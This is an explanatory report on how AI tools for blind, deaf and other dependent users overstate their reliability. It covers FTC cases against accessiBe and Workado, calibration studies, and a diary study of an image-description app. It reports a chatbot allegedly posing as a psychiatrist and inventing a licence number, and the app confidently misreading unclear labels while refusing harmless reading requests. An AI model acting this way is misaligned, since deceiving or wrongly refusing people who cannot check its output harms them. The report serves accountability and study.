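# Overstated reliability of AI for disabled and other vulnerable users, and how to match claims to performance

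## What is overclaiming, and why does it matter more when the user cannot check?

Blind people use artificial intelligence (AI) apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI to describe photographs and read labels aloud. Deaf people follow conversations through automatic captions. People with depression or anxiety talk to chatbots, and schools run students' essays through software that estimates whether an AI wrote them. Some of these products have many users. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) reports more than 500,000 Android downloads each for Lookout and TapTapSee, two apps for blind users, and more than 5 million for the captioning app Otter.

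*More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans, who said AI tools helped them ask less of their families, keep more of their affairs private and feel more independent. But some tools have performed worse than their makers claimed or their confident tone suggested, and the people relying on them often had no way to notice.

Overclaiming means stating or implying that a tool is more accurate, effective or safe than the evidence shows for the people who use it. A figure can be accurate for sighted testers in good light and still be an overclaim when a company uses it to sell the tool to blind people. Similarly, when a company aims a claim at a particular group, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, considers how the claim would affect a reasonable member of that group.

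### The forms an overclaim takes

An overclaim is easiest to test when it includes a number. Workado, a software company, advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose text found 53 percent accuracy, not much better than chance. The agency alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. Under the FTC's final order, Workado may advertise the effectiveness of such a product only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Lawyers call this duty substantiation, and a company can violate it by publishing a guess, even if the figure later turns out to be right.

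A promise of legal compliance is harder to test, because the buyer has to know what the law requires. The FTC brought a case against accessiBe over such a promise, after the company sold an AI add-on as a way to make websites meet accessibility standards. Testing a claim of clinical benefit, such as that a chatbot relieves depression, requires a trial that compares users over several weeks with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. An accuracy score can't settle the claim, because it doesn't measure whether users' depression improves.

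An AI product can overclaim in conversation as well as in advertising. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a service where people build chatbot characters and talk to them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks a court to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. According to Michigan Public (2026), the suit concerns a character named "Emilie" whose description on the platform read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When a state investigator described feeling sad and empty, the chatbot allegedly offered an assessment and later supplied a fake Pennsylvania licence number. The company declined to discuss the suit but said that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful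 Medical Practice*. Still, it is unclear whether a distressed person will believe a general disclaimer at the edge of the screen or a specific claim in the conversation. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bars AI products from using terms that imply a licensed health professional is providing the advice, and it covers how the product functions as well as how a company advertises it.

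Tone can also imply that an answer is reliable. A language model writes fluent, assured sentences whether or not it has good grounds for them. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) gives the example of a visually impaired person holding two nearly identical medicine boxes. The app answers without hesitation, she picks the box it indicates, and only a later check reveals the mistake. She had inferred from the app's tone that the answer was reliable, though nobody had told her so.

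### Calibration in the model, the advertisement and the user

Researchers use the term calibration for how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, about 90 of them are right. A model that gets only 70 right is overconfident, and one that gets 99 right is underconfident.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to attach probabilities to their answers. The models, which newer ones have since replaced, averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy tests. But on the hardest version of one task, which asked for a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of success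 was 9.6%.

Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and assigns 50% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated but close to useless for reading a pill bottle.

Advertisements and users' trust can also be calibrated. An advertisement is calibrated when the advertised performance matches what customers actually get. A user's trust is calibrated when they expect the tool to be right about as often as it is. The model, the advertisement, or the user's trust can be miscalibrated even when the other two are not. For example, suppose an app correctly reads 80% of the medicine labels its blind customers photograph. The model might give each reading a sensible probability while the company advertises 98%, a figure it got from clear studio pictures. Or the company might publish an accurate 80% while the model gives every reading a probability of 99%, so nobody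 can tell which readings are more likely to be wrong. Or the model and the advertisement might both be calibrated, but the user trusts a wrong reading because the app reads the text aloud without the probability.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence for that last failure. Participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o with the models' explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers also read the models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. The participants' confidence was higher for the right one only about 59 or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations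 made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Trust is a belief, but how the user acts on each answer ultimately matters more. Appropriate reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system will get good results, but they are only complying with it. They would have accepted wrong answers just as readily. Under-reliance, the opposite mistake, is also harmful, because a blind person who gives up on an app after one bad experience loses all its correct readings.

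### Dependence belongs to the situation

The Steyvers experiments recruited US adults online without selecting for any disability. Most lacked specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice questions, so they could hardly check the model's answers during the task. Participants chose the model's answer in 82% of their responses. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those same questions.

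A dependent user relies on a tool's output and has little or no independent way to check it while using it. Blindness does not by itself make someone a dependent user. Choudhury notes that a blind person can verify a description of a photo's background if the photo was taken inside their own house, but not if it was taken outdoors. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scans the barcode on a can, then checks whether the AI's description agrees. Another takes three or four photographs from different angles and believes the app if it keeps giving the same answer, though this check is weaker than it looks because a model can repeat the same mistake. A third calls a human volunteer when the AI is unreliable with money or documents. For medication labels, blind users in *Say It My Way* (2026) preferred to confirm with a sighted person or compare several AI tools.

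A blind person using AI to read a pill label depends on it much less with a barcode or a neighbour to hand than alone at midnight with two bottles of the same shape. A deaf person reading captions in a clinic will probably spot a garbled sentence, but "fifteen milligrams" in place of "fifty" looks normal. Asking the doctor to write the dose down removes the dependence, if anyone thinks of it. A teenager in distress at night can read every word a chatbot produces, but has no one else to ask and may not be in a state of mind to weigh bad advice. By the next afternoon, both may have changed.

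One person Dey and colleagues interviewed caught an error in a measurement task, but only because they already knew the subject. The researchers point out that people often turn to AI when they have no other source, which is when they are least able to notice its errors.

Policy documents often call the people in these examples "vulnerable", a contested label that some disabled people reject. Jane Campbell, a disability campaigner and member of the UK House of Lords, accepts in *The Vulnerables* (2020) that everyone is vulnerable at times, but calls it "a transitional state, not an absolute one". Someone who stays out all night in sub-zero weather is vulnerable to hypothermia, but nobody would treat that as their identity. Campbell also makes a practical complaint that during the pandemic the authorities put "the vulnerable" on a list and sent them guidance, when disabled people had asked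 for delivery slots and protective equipment. Braddy, who directs the US National Council on Independent Living, argues in *Rethinking the Word 'Vulnerable'* that disability is not a risk factor. On this view, inaccessible equipment, poor housing and discrimination create the risk, and the label leads to policies that protect people instead of empowering them.

Some bioethicists take a position between that view and the older habit of classing whole groups as vulnerable. As *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains, they describe "layers" of vulnerability, which can come from a person's age or health as well as from social conditions, and which cause harm only when something in the situation triggers them. Braddy would presumably disagree that health is a source of vulnerability. But Braddy and these bioethicists all reject the idea that vulnerability is a fixed condition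 that defines a group. This matters for AI tools because, if dependence comes largely from the situation, a developer can reduce it, for instance by adding a barcode check or a quick way to reach a human, which is better than keeping blind people away from the app.

### How an error becomes harm

A wrong answer does no damage by itself. The user has to miss the error and then act on it. The expected harm from each use is therefore roughly:

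error rate × chance that the user misses the error × cost of acting on it

Suppose an app misreads 2% of medicine labels, so that it gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000 readings (these numbers are invented). A user who can check each reading against a barcode might catch 18 of the errors and act on 2, while one who has no way to check might catch 2 and act on 18. The app is equally accurate for both users, but the second acts on nine times as many wrong answers and so is more likely to be harmed.

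An advertised accuracy figure describes only how often an app makes errors. Overclaiming does harm mostly by making those errors more likely to go unnoticed, because a person who believes the app is nearly always right has little reason to take another photograph or phone a volunteer. This is the main reason overclaiming matters more when the user cannot check. Someone who can see the label will discover the exaggeration fairly soon, but for someone who cannot, the maker's claim may be most of the evidence they have. Overclaiming can also make errors more harmful by encouraging people to use the app to identify medicines as well as soup.

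Users who cannot check an AI's output do seem likely to miss its errors. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) summarises earlier research in which blind and low-vision people who accepted a recognition tool's output were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. Blind users also often blame their own photograph for a bad description, which keeps them from learning how often the model fails. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites related work in which some users treated AI as more authoritative than it was. However, the people Dey and colleagues interviewed were fairly sceptical, and most kept financial, medical and navigation questions for a human. This is sensible, but it makes users responsible for spotting failures, and it works only if they know in advance which questions will turn out to be serious.

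An average can also hide harm that is concentrated in hard cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 uses are easy: the app errs in 1% of them, and the user misses a tenth of the errors. The other 100 are hard: the app errs in 20%, and the user misses nine-tenths of the errors. The app is right about 97% of the time overall, but it produces about 19 undetected errors, 18 of them in the hard cases. These numbers are again invented, but the pattern fits the evidence. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen who worked on the study that Hildebrandt reports, says the risk of error is greatest in complex situations, when people most need help and are least able to notice that something is wrong.

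### Where the evidence falls short of the claim

A company can overclaim without lying, for example by publishing a carefully measured figure that does not hold for users who depend on its tool. Three gaps account for much of this kind of overclaiming.

Companies often test a tool on data from people unlike its disabled or vulnerable users, whether they collect the data themselves or use a benchmark built by researchers. Søgaard and colleagues examined the usual tests for models that answer questions about images and found that sighted people had taken most of the pictures, for ordinary purposes. A blind person photographing a packet may blur the text or cut off half of it, and a score on sighted people's pictures is weak evidence of how well the model will handle that photo. Speech recognition has the same problem when the test recordings leave out people whose speech is unusual.

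The test may also have been too easy. The standard images had clear subjects, and the questions were short, often in English, with obvious answers. Søgaard's team instead began with a questionnaire, with 106 respondents, and built five sets of tasks from what blind and visually impaired people said they needed, then tested 13 freely available models on them. The models did best on simple questions with clear visual cues. Most struggled to read Braille from a photo, and they recognised ordinary objects more readily than the assistive equipment many blind people use every day. The team also included questions that had no reliable answer in the picture, because a test with only answerable questions cannot show whether a model will decline to answer when its evidence is too weak.

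Finally, the tool may have a measure of its uncertainty that never reaches the user, such as the hidden probabilities in the Steyvers experiments. Choudhury describes another example, the heat map often laid over a picture to explain which parts influenced an image model's output. A blind user can see neither the map nor the picture. Dey and colleagues point out that a screen-reader user may also get no signal that a response has stalled or stopped halfway, which a sighted person can see.

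The person who hears a claim about a tool is often not the person the tool affects. A website owner buys an accessibility add-on, and a blind customer finds that the checkout does not work. A school buys a detector of AI-written text, and a student has to answer a false accusation. Dodd (2026), in *AI Safety and Disability*, summarises a search of eight incident databases that found 79 cases of AI harm to disabled people. The largest group, 37 cases, involved the denial of vital resources. It included a hiring tool that screened out disabled candidates and algorithms that US states used to allocate Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Databases like these collect whatever people happen to report, so they cannot show how common such harm is, but they do show that when an agency or an employer chooses the software, the people it is used on bear the consequences of its mistakes.

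The buyer may even gain from a tool that serves the user badly. Dodd also relays a 2020 warning that managers looking for savings would replace interpreters with imperfect automatic captions too early. A clinic that does this saves the interpreter's fee, while the deaf patient has to work out what the doctor said. Better advertising may not reach that patient, and the FTC's test of a reasonable member of the target group may not help much either. If a company pitches its claim to website owners, the test seems to depend on how a reasonable website owner would understand it, rather than a blind customer who cannot use the site's checkout.

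## What did regulators find when companies overstated what their AI could do?

accessiBe advertised its add-on for website owners, accessWidget, as an automatic way to make a site usable by disabled people. In January 2025 the FTC accused the company of deceptive advertising. accessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them.

### How an overlay changes a page

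A blind person usually browses the web with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. The screen reader works from the page's code, where the site's developer should have given each image, button and heading a name and a role. If the developer left out the name of a shopping-cart icon, a blind visitor hears only "button", or nothing.

accessWidget is an overlay, a script that runs in the visitor's browser after the page loads. The script looks for missing or faulty code and inserts corrections, such as a description for an image or a way to open a menu from the keyboard. It also adds a panel where visitors can enlarge the text, change the colours or stop animations. The site's own code stays as it was, so the faults come back if the owner removes the script.

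Some of these repairs are mechanical. A program can measure the contrast between text and background and detect when an image has no description. Writing the description is harder because the right words depend on what the image is for. "Meat on a plate" may accurately describe a photograph on a restaurant's menu, but a customer who wants to order needs the name of the dish.

accessiBe promised compliance with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard. Under WCAG, visitors must be able to operate everything on a page from the keyboard, images need text alternatives, and tables need code that lets a screen reader announce the row and column headings. As the FTC's *Complaint* against accessiBe explains, the criteria come in three levels, A, AA and AAA, and most accessibility rules ask for AA. A site reaches AA only by satisfying every relevant criterion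 at levels A and AA. One unlabelled button can therefore put a site out of compliance, which makes a promise about "any website" very hard to keep.

### What accessiBe promised, and the faults the FTC alleged

accessiBe said that its interface panel covered about 30% of the WCAG requirements at once and that its AI handled the other 70% within 48 hours. (In another video its former chief executive put the split at 20% and 80%.) The AI would then rescan the site every 24 hours to repair anything new. One advertisement offered compliance "in 48 hours for only $490 per year", the price for a site of under 1,000 pages.

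According to the FTC, manual testing of banking, medical, housing, education and other sites with accessWidget installed found failures at levels A and AA. Several involved images. A screen reader described a picture of filet mignon or bison filets as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". Other pictures had file names or strings of digits as descriptions. One e-book shop had hidden its "featured book" images from screen readers, so blind customers had no way to know they were there.

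Other faults stopped people from completing tasks. Keyboard users could find themselves unable to move from one month to the next in a reservation form. Some sites didn't announce that an item had been added to the shopping cart or that a required form field was still empty. On a mortgage calculator, the screen reader read "text" where sighted visitors saw a down payment of 20%.

A few of the errors would have been hard to notice. On one menu, the screen reader announced that the dessert tab was selected while the page showed appetisers. A blind diner might work that out from the food, but someone who hears a confident, wrong description of a product photo has no such clue.

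In its complaint, the FTC says the faults appeared "in a number of instances" but doesn't say how many sites its testers examined or what share failed, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The complaint also doesn't usually establish whether the overlay introduced a fault or just failed to remove one. These gaps do little to weaken the FTC's case, because a promise about any website is false if some websites remain inaccessible. The most damaging allegation is that accessiBe's own staff checked sites by hand and found errors on nearly all of them.

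The FTC also alleged that accessiBe did not adequately disclose its product's limits. Without extra paid services, the product did not repair PDFs, audio, video and several other kinds of content. It also did nothing for pages on another company's domain, where many sites send customers to pay or book, so a blind customer could still be unable to complete a purchase. accessiBe mentioned these limits, if at all, in places like its terms of service and blog posts. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the deception charge but took no position on whether the law requires a site owner to make those outside pages accessible.

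### Reviews that accessiBe paid for

The FTC alleged that accessiBe had paid for some reviews that looked independent and had drafted, edited or approved the text. The company paid $1,900 for a review on Webdesigner Depot and $850 for an article on uxplanet.org, both design sites. In some cases it asked publishers to leave out the label "sponsored". Webdesigner Depot added a disclosure in small print at the end of its review only after readers complained.

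The FTC says accessiBe also hired a marketing company to produce many similar reviews and push criticism lower in Google's results. This would have hurt blind people indirectly, by making it harder for website owners to learn whether an overlay works. Most owners don't use a screen reader and can't easily tell for themselves, so they rely on what other people report. Complaints by screen reader users are the best evidence they could get.

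### What blind users said, and how accessiBe replied

Blind users had objected years earlier. In June 2021, the board of the National Federation of the Blind, a US membership organisation, revoked accessiBe's sponsorship of its annual convention. The board also accused the company of scorning blind people's concerns and overstating what automated testing could do without human testers. In a resolution the following month, the National Federation of the Blind (2021) condemned the company's marketing, including what it called false claims that one line of code could make a website comply with WCAG.

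The FTC later took much the same view of the compliance claims, but its final order came almost four years after the resolution. In this case, organised users' complaints were an early and fairly accurate warning, although a resolution does not measure performance.

accessiBe's *Making the internet more accessible for everyone*, its public answer to the settlement, disputes the case. The company says it settled to avoid a long legal process, that the FTC relied largely on information from 2019 to 2022, and that the agency may have used flawed testing methods. Working with outside experts, accessiBe says, it could not reproduce many of the alleged errors. That could be true without showing that the FTC was wrong, because websites change constantly and so does the overlay. The statement does not address the company's own internal tests.

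accessiBe also says that the complaint did not challenge its product's ability to make sites comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), and that the allegations were about endorsements and "caveats regarding WCAG conformance claims". It is right that the charges concern WCAG and not the ADA. But "caveats" undersells the main charge, which is that the central compliance claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The company adds that no customer has lost a court case because accessWidget failed to support a site's accessibility. A record of court losses leaves out any customer who settled, and a blind visitor could still have been unable to use the site. accessiBe now sells a service that combines its automated tools with manual testing and custom repairs, which is closer to what its critics had asked for.

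### Who the accessiBe order protects

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 April 2025 required accessiBe to pay $1 million. The company may not claim that an automated product can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. It must disclose its connections with reviewers, and it must tell buyers before they pay that the product does not repair pages on other companies' domains. The order lasts 20 years. When the FTC announced the settlement, it said each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744.

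The FTC may use accessiBe's payment for refunds, so *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises*, a commentary on the case, is imprecise in calling it a fine. The order directs accessiBe to hand over customer details so that the agency can compensate "all purchasers or subscribers". Blind people who could not book a table or finish a mortgage form were not purchasers or subscribers. The FTC may spend any remaining money on other relief connected with the case, but the order guarantees nothing to the people the faults shut out.

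Critics asked for more than the order required. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, called $1 million "the cost of doing business" and wanted accessiBe to acknowledge disabled people's feedback and to state in its marketing that the product does not make sites compliant and may create new risks. Accessible Web, a company that commented on the order, pointed out that a site owner who installs an ineffective product in good faith may delay installing one that works. In letters to the commenters, the FTC (2025) agreed that deceptive advertising about accessibility does harm but declined to change the terms, which it considered matched to the advertising it had challenged.

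### Workado's 98%, and what the 53% measured

The FTC's case against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, is simpler because the company advertised a specific accuracy rate. It said its detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text, and that it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado says the company took the 98.3% figure from students' results on academic text. The students, in Norway, had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it free online as RoBERTa-academic-detector. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday prose, including text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, none of which the students had used in training. The FTC says Workado ran no tests of its own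 on that kind of text.

The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model correctly identified 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC's announcement gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general content, and an FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, however, 53.2% is only the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If both of the students' figures came from a test of 1,000 texts, half by people and half by AI, the model would have caught 266 of the 500 AI texts. To be right on 745 texts overall, it would also have had to clear 479 of the 500 human texts, wrongly flagging 21, whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag about 250.

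So the detector may have been poor at catching AI text without being especially prone to accusing people, but this is uncertain because the two figures may come from different tests. The false positive rate, the share of human-written texts a detector wrongly flags, is what matters to a student accused of cheating, and neither the 98% nor the 53% measures it. Workado advertised false positives as a strength, telling customers the detector was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". There is separate evidence on detectors' errors on the work of second-language students.

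The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 required no payment, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Workado had to send its subscribers an email, worded by the FTC, saying that the agency alleged the company lacked proof for its 98% claim. The email does not include the 74.5% or 53.2% figures, so subscribers don't get a better number to replace the old one. It also does not go to people who used the free version or to people whose writing a subscriber had put through the detector.

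### What counts as enough evidence

Both orders require companies to substantiate their claims with "competent and reliable evidence", which they define as tests, research or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated this evidence objectively, using methods "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". There must also be enough evidence, of high enough quality, to show that the claim is true when considered alongside everything else known on the question.

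This standard rules out what Workado allegedly did. The 98.3% figure came from a real test, but a test on research abstracts cannot show how well a detector handles marketing copy. The standard does not set a minimum level of performance, so Workado could sell a detector that is right 75% of the time if it said so and could prove it.

The orders also do not explicitly require evidence for an accessibility product to come from disabled people, or require a company to report results for them separately. The wording arguably already requires this in some cases. If accessiBe claims that blind people can use a site, a test in which nobody uses a screen reader would hardly show that the claim is true. A software scan would probably not be enough either, because the FTC's complaint cites experts who say that no automated tool alone can establish whether a site meets accessibility standards. But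 a test by a sighted person who knows how to use a screen reader might satisfy the orders, and that person may easily get past problems that would stop someone who depends on one every day.

The Workado order comes closer to dealing with this. The company must keep documents explaining why its test data are appropriate "given the expected use cases", along with records of where the data came from and what they contained. The accessiBe order has no equivalent requirement, though the company must keep any test results or complaints that cast doubt on its claims. It is a pity that the order doesn't require a written explanation of why the testers resembled the intended users. Writing one would take little effort and would expose the most common reason a figure doesn't apply to those users, which is that the testers were unlike them.

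Both companies can keep this evidence private unless the FTC asks for it. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted Workado to publish the detector's effectiveness on its website. The FTC refused, saying that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep records were enough protection.

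The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), an earlier account of the settlement, describes a requirement to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such requirement, though its definitions still refer to one by name. Publishing the statement would have helped dependent users more than most of the terms that survived, because outsiders could have checked whether the evidence covered such users.

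### Whether the change in US policy has undone the orders

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the FTC to review its open investigations on the same basis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC first acted on the plan in December 2025, when it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. The FTC said the original complaint had not met the legal requirements, and an official objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". That reasoning does not apply to accessiBe or Workado, whose cases concerned the sellers' own claims.

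Neither order appears to have changed. The FTC's *Workado, LLC* case page showed no change as of January 2026, and its *accessiBe Inc* entry still listed that order as final in March. Their timing suggests the orders are fairly secure. The commissioners approved the accessiBe settlement 5–0 in January 2025, before the change of administration, and made it final by a 3–0 vote in April. They finalised the Workado order in August, a month after the Action Plan.

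The FTC has continued to bring cases over false claims about AI. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "Active Listening" marketing service. The customers were businesses, as accessiBe's were.

More recently, the FTC warned in a 2026 draft policy statement that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and should return to protecting consumers. The proposal seems unlikely to threaten state rules like one that stops a chatbot from posing as a doctor, because such a rule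 makes the chatbot's output more accurate. The effect on a rule that made a chatbot withhold an answer is less clear.

### State lawsuits over safety

States have also sued over claims that AI products are safe. Eight sued OpenAI in October 2026, and California filed a suit in November. "Safe" is harder to test than "98% accurate" because a court has to decide what users would take the word to mean and how much harm is compatible with it. A company can also point to the millions of conversations in which nothing went wrong.

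Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI over the chatbot that allegedly called itself a psychiatrist relies on the state's rules about who may practise medicine. The state does not have to measure how good the advice was, because those rules prohibit unlicensed practice even if the advice is excellent. The company's answer about fictional characters and disclaimers concerns whether anyone would take the chatbot's claim seriously. If Pennsylvania wins, other states could use the same approach against chatbots that claim a professional licence, but it would not apply to a chatbot that gives bad advice without claiming one.

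### What the EU requires a company to state

The European Union's AI Act requires nearly the disclosure that the FTC's orders lack. An American company that makes no claim about its product's accuracy usually doesn't have to provide evidence of it. Under Articles 13 and 15 of the Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in its instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on.

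The Act's weakness is in what it counts as high-risk. The list includes systems that grade students or monitor tests for cheating, and some that decide who receives public benefits. AI in medical devices can also qualify. The list does not specifically include apps that describe photographs to blind people, or website overlays. The instructions also go to the organisation that deploys the system, so a school might read that a tool performs worse for some pupils and never tell those pupils.

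These duties were due to apply to most listed systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the distortion. But overstating what a product can do would seldom meet all the conditions. For example, a label-reading app that is wrong more often than advertised misleads its blind users without obviously exploiting their blindness. The ban would more plausibly cover a companion chatbot designed to keep a lonely, disabled user from leaving.

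### Wellness products, medical devices and AI therapy

In the United States, the amount of evidence a mental health app needs before it goes on sale depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Software intended to diagnose or treat a disease is a medical device under federal law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a condition. An app sold to "treat depression" is therefore a medical device, while one sold to "help you manage stress" usually is not.

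A company can therefore avoid FDA oversight by softening its claims without changing the chatbot, and a depressed person may still use it in the same way. The FTC's substantiation rule covers the softer claim too, but "helps you manage stress" requires much less proof than "treats depression", and the FTC normally acts after people have bought the product. Trials can test whether such apps do what they promise.

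Some states have passed laws specifically on AI therapy. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. A Nevada law from the same year prohibits AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human.

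Utah's rule is the easiest to comply with and probably protects people least, since they can know they are talking to a machine and still believe what it tells them. The Illinois law is the most restrictive and would do the most harm if chatbots help people who cannot get a therapist. It also exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, which gives companies another reason to relabel their products before changing them.

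## How often are AI descriptions wrong for blind people, and do they notice?

When 20 blind and low-vision people used an image-description app in late 2024, about a quarter of its answers to their questions contained something false. They still rated its information "trustworthy" or better in 61% of the diary entries where they gave a rating. Other studies show that the error rate depends heavily on the photo and the question. Errors are much more likely with small print on a blurred medicine packet than with a clear picture of a cereal box.

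### From the photo to the answer

In most of these apps, the user takes a photo and the app sends it to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The app also sends written instructions that the user never sees. The model converts the picture into numbers that represent its shapes, colours and lettering, then writes a description piece by piece, picking words that fit the picture and the instructions. A screen reader or the app's own voice reads the description aloud. If the user asks a follow-up question, the app typically resends the photo with the conversation so far.

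Errors can enter at any of these steps. The photo may cut off the words the user needs, and a follow-up question can't recover them because the app sends the same photo again. The hidden instructions may require short answers, so the model leaves out the flavour or the dose. The model may also complete a half-visible word with a likely guess. Researchers call the result a hallucination when neither the picture nor the facts support it. A false statement stays in the conversation and may affect later answers.

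### Good descriptions and much weaker answers

The late-2024 figures come from a diary study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The team built their own app, VisionPal, because commercial apps don't let researchers collect usage data. They modelled it on Seeing AI and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the same family as the models that Seeing AI and Be My AI were using. Each participant used the app for two weeks between October and December 2024. Together they made 551 diary entries and asked 626 follow-up questions.

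About 92% of the first descriptions contained no hallucinations. The researchers gave each description 3 points for no hallucinations, 2 for one and 1 for more than one, and the average was 2.9. In their earlier study of an app with an older captioning model, only 32% of descriptions matched what a person would have said about the scene.

The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The researchers judged that 549 of the 626 questions could be answered from the photo. VisionPal answered 311 of these (56.6%) correctly and another 35 correctly but incompletely. Another 122 answers (22.2%) contained false information, including 79 that contained nothing else. The app declined to answer 59 questions (10.8%) and ignored or failed to respond to the other 22.

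The 22.2% is a share of all the answerable questions, including those VisionPal did not answer. Someone who has just heard an answer needs to know how often the answers given are wrong. Of the 468 answers VisionPal gave, 26% contained something false.

The app had the most trouble with text. Participants asked 156 questions about words, numbers or graphics in a photo, more than about anything else. The app gave false information in response to 54 of them (34.6%) and abstained on 28. It answered 64 correctly, at least in part, so 46% of the text answers it gave contained an error. Many of the errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The app did better on visible features, such as the colour of a shirt, answering 77% of those questions correctly.

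GPT-4o's first descriptions were easier to get right than its answers to follow-up questions. VisionPal's instructions called for a one-sentence first description, and the score counted only false content, so "a box of medication" would get full marks even if the user needed the dose. In follow-up questions, users asked for the details that a short description can leave out. The results therefore don't show that GPT-4o became much less capable once a conversation began. When a company demonstrates such an app by having someone photograph a room and hear a fluent summary, it is showing what the app does best.

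VisionPal also abstained at the wrong times. Most of its refusals concerned text or the identity of a person or object, often because the model treated the content as sensitive. It read one participant's letter about salary payments in full but refused to read similar details for another. But when text was too unclear to read, it tended to answer confidently anyway. The 26% figure excludes the 77 questions that the photo couldn't answer, so it doesn't measure this problem.

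### What the trust ratings show

Participants gave the app's information an average trust score of 3.76 out of 5, where 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 "trustworthy". They chose one of the two lowest scores in only 26 of the 446 entries with a completed survey. They typically gave low scores when something exposed an error straight away. When one participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould, the app said no, but a friend nearby could see the mould. The app gave another participant the wrong seat number on a plane, and they found out while boarding.

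We can't tell from these ratings exactly how many errors went unnoticed. Each rating covered a whole entry, including the first description, which was usually right, and participants left the survey unfinished in 105 entries. But there were 122 false answers and only 26 low ratings, which suggests that participants missed many errors.

One participant gradually stopped checking VisionPal's answers after it had been right many times. But the app was more reliable at some tasks than others, so someone who learns to trust it from its descriptions of rooms and clothes will trust it too much on a medicine label.

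The study was small, and all 20 participants had experience with such apps. Beginners might catch fewer errors. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since, so the figures describe what users got in late 2024, and newer models may well do better.

### What a flawed photo does to accuracy

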